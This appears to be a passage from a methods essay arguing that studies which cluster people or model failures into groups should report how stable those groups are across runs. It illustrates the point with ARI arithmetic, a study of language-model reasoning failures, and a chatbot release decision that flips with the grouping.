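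An average ARI can hide a rival that the runs did find. Say that 90% of runs return one grouping, 10% return another, and the ARI between the two is 0.2. Two runs disagree 18% of the time, so the average is

0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.86.

The average ARI could be the same if all thirty runs differed slightly, with a few people near the boundaries changing groups, or if a tenth of the runs led analysts to describe a different population. A histogram of the ARI values, or a list of the distinct solutions with their frequency and fit, shows which of these happened.

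### A model report from research on reasoning failures

A study that grouped language models' failures instead of people includes a good example of such a check. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) took 1,625 problems that models had failed and used k-means to sort them into four types, based on three features of the models' word-by-word probabilities. They calculated the starting centres from hand-made rules, so a sceptic could suspect that the rules determined the types.

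To test this, they repeated the clustering from 50 random starts and matched the new groups one to one with the published types. They then checked the paper's claim that one type accounts for most failures of a model that came from another family and was not used to form the groups. In 42 of the 50 runs, the largest share of that model's 251 failures fell in the same type as before. The largest share averaged 80% and ranged from 71% to 82%.

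This takes one paragraph of an appendix, and from it a reader learns how many starts there were, how the labels were matched, which conclusion was being checked and how often it failed. Few papers on value groups give this much detail. The range is also better than the published figure of 82.9%, or 208 failures, which is slightly above the highest count from any random start (206). "About 80%" would be a fairer summary.

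The report would be more useful for value groups if its appendix also gave the adjusted Rand index (ARI) and the fit of the eight runs that disagreed. Without the ARI, readers can't tell whether the other types may have been more or less stable than the one the appendix follows. The fit would show whether the eight runs were poor local optima or near ties. Those runs are also a good argument for using 50 starts. If the true rate of disagreement is 16%, a study with ten runs would have had a 17% chance of seeing no disagreement.

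### Does the decision change with the groups?

A small change in the groups can reverse a decision, even though much larger changes can leave it the same. Researchers who recommend a policy, a principle or a reward should therefore work out which one each run would lead them to choose, and report how often the choice stays the same. They should also report who gains and who loses when it changes.

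Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users and its developers are choosing between two versions, X and Y. They choose the version whose worst-off group has the higher average satisfaction.

| Users | Satisfaction with X | Satisfaction with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 600 in camp P | 80 | 70 |
| 300 in camp Q | 70 | 65 |
| 100 in camp R | 30 | 60 |

One run of the clustering program puts P and R together and leaves Q separate. Q is then the worst-off group under both versions, scoring 70 under X and 65 under Y, so the developers release X. Another run puts P and Q together and leaves R separate. The worst-off group then scores 30 under X and 60 under Y, so they release Y. Both runs find two groups in the same data, but the satisfaction of the 100 people in R depends on which run the developers happen to use.

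The comparison should include a version with no groups. If the developers would make the same choice from the overall averages, the groups aren't affecting the decision, and their instability matters less. In this example the averages favour X by 72 to 67.5, so the separation of R is the only reason to choose Y. A claim that R exists must therefore meet the full discovery standard.

Studies can also compare their groups with random ones, as Islah and colleagues did for their own system. After a failed attempt, that system can try again or intervene in the model's reasoning in one of several ways. A rule picks the intervention according to which of the three features stands out. (The groups this rule forms are not the four k-means types.) On 528 problems that were hard but fixable, trying again succeeded 16.3% of the time, interventions picked by the rule 28.5%, and interventions assigned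 at random 26.6%. About 10 of the 12 percentage points gained therefore came from intervening at all, and only about 2 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.6) came from matching the intervention to the problem.

A problem counted as fixable only if some intervention had beaten simple retrying, so the choice of problems makes every intervention look better than it is. Across all 1,423 failures with recorded outcomes, the rule and simple retrying tied. A paper on value groups that reported only the 12-point gain would badly mislead readers about how much the groups contribute.

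### Objections to the standard

A fixed seed lets anyone reproduce the result exactly, which helps in finding errors in the code. Some researchers regard this as enough, but one seed doesn't show what groups other seeds would have given or how many seeds the authors tried. If a tenth of seeds give an unusually neat set of groups, an author who tries 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one such set. Publishing all the runs removes the temptation to report only the neatest.

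Another reply is that consensus clustering already solves the problem. The analyst runs the program many times, often on random subsamples, and records for each pair of people the share of runs that put them in the same group. Clustering people by these shares gives the consensus groups, which depend much less on any one seed. They are a reasonable choice when a project needs a single grouping, as is the prototype run that Rieger and colleagues select for topic models.

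Consensus clustering can still find stable groups in data that contain none. When Pinto and colleagues clustered artificial answers that were correlated but had no groups, every start gave the same partition. A consensus table built from those starts would contain only zeros and ones, the pattern analysts hope to see from real groups.

Even with subsampling, the consensus can look almost perfect when the population has no boundary between groups. Suppose 2,000 people's scores follow a single bell curve, and an analyst uses k-means to split random subsamples of 1,600 in two. By a normal approximation, the cut moves between subsamples with a standard deviation of only about 0.02, on a scale where the scores have a standard deviation of 1. About 96% of people are more than three times that distance from the usual cut, so nearly every subsample puts each of them on the same side.

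The final grouping can also misrepresent the runs behind it. If person B is with A in half of the runs and with C in the other half, a rule that links any two people grouped together in at least half of the runs will put all three in one group, even though A and C were never together. When two solutions fit equally well, a consensus may reflect only the more frequent one. Researchers who use the method should publish the table of pairs and build the same table for null data.

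Analysts may also choose settings just to get high stability. Rieger and colleagues discuss a method that tunes topic models to be as stable as possible, and they warn that some settings may give higher stability whatever the texts contain. An analyst who wanted a high ARI could use fewer groups or drop the questions on which people are hardest to classify. The proposed standard therefore includes the spread of ARI but sets no minimum value, and authors should report whether they used stability to choose their settings.

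The computation needed for repeated runs is an obstacle for large reward models but not for most surveys. Even with a large model, researchers can often repeat just the steps that need little computation. Islah and colleagues generated the failed attempts once and repeated the clustering 50 times, and Eldagla and colleagues kept the language model frozen while they refitted the rewards. Researchers should state that such reruns miss variation from the part they held fixed. If they can complete only five full runs, they should still report them and note that five matching results are compatible with a different answer in as many as 45% of runs.

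Finally, many researchers say they meant their groups as useful summaries rather than discoveries. Trajectory researchers have long distinguished the two. Van de Schoot and colleagues explain that an analyst can treat the classes as an approximation to a continuous distribution or as real kinds of people. They cite a review which found that most researchers took the second view and gave the classes descriptive names, although true discoveries of distinct groups were relatively rare.

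A paper that consistently takes the first view can skip the null model, but it should show that the summary is useful by comparing it with a simpler one, such as a score on one or two dimensions. This is possible even where usefulness seems subjective. Gelauff describes a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people saw different summaries of a public consultation and felt better represented by one based on the theory of collective choice than by the one from Polis.

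Authors should also choose wording that matches their claim. "We divided respondents into three groups by their support for tradition" presents the groups as a summary, while "There are three kinds of citizen" is a claim of discovery, even if the limitations section later calls the groups a simplification.
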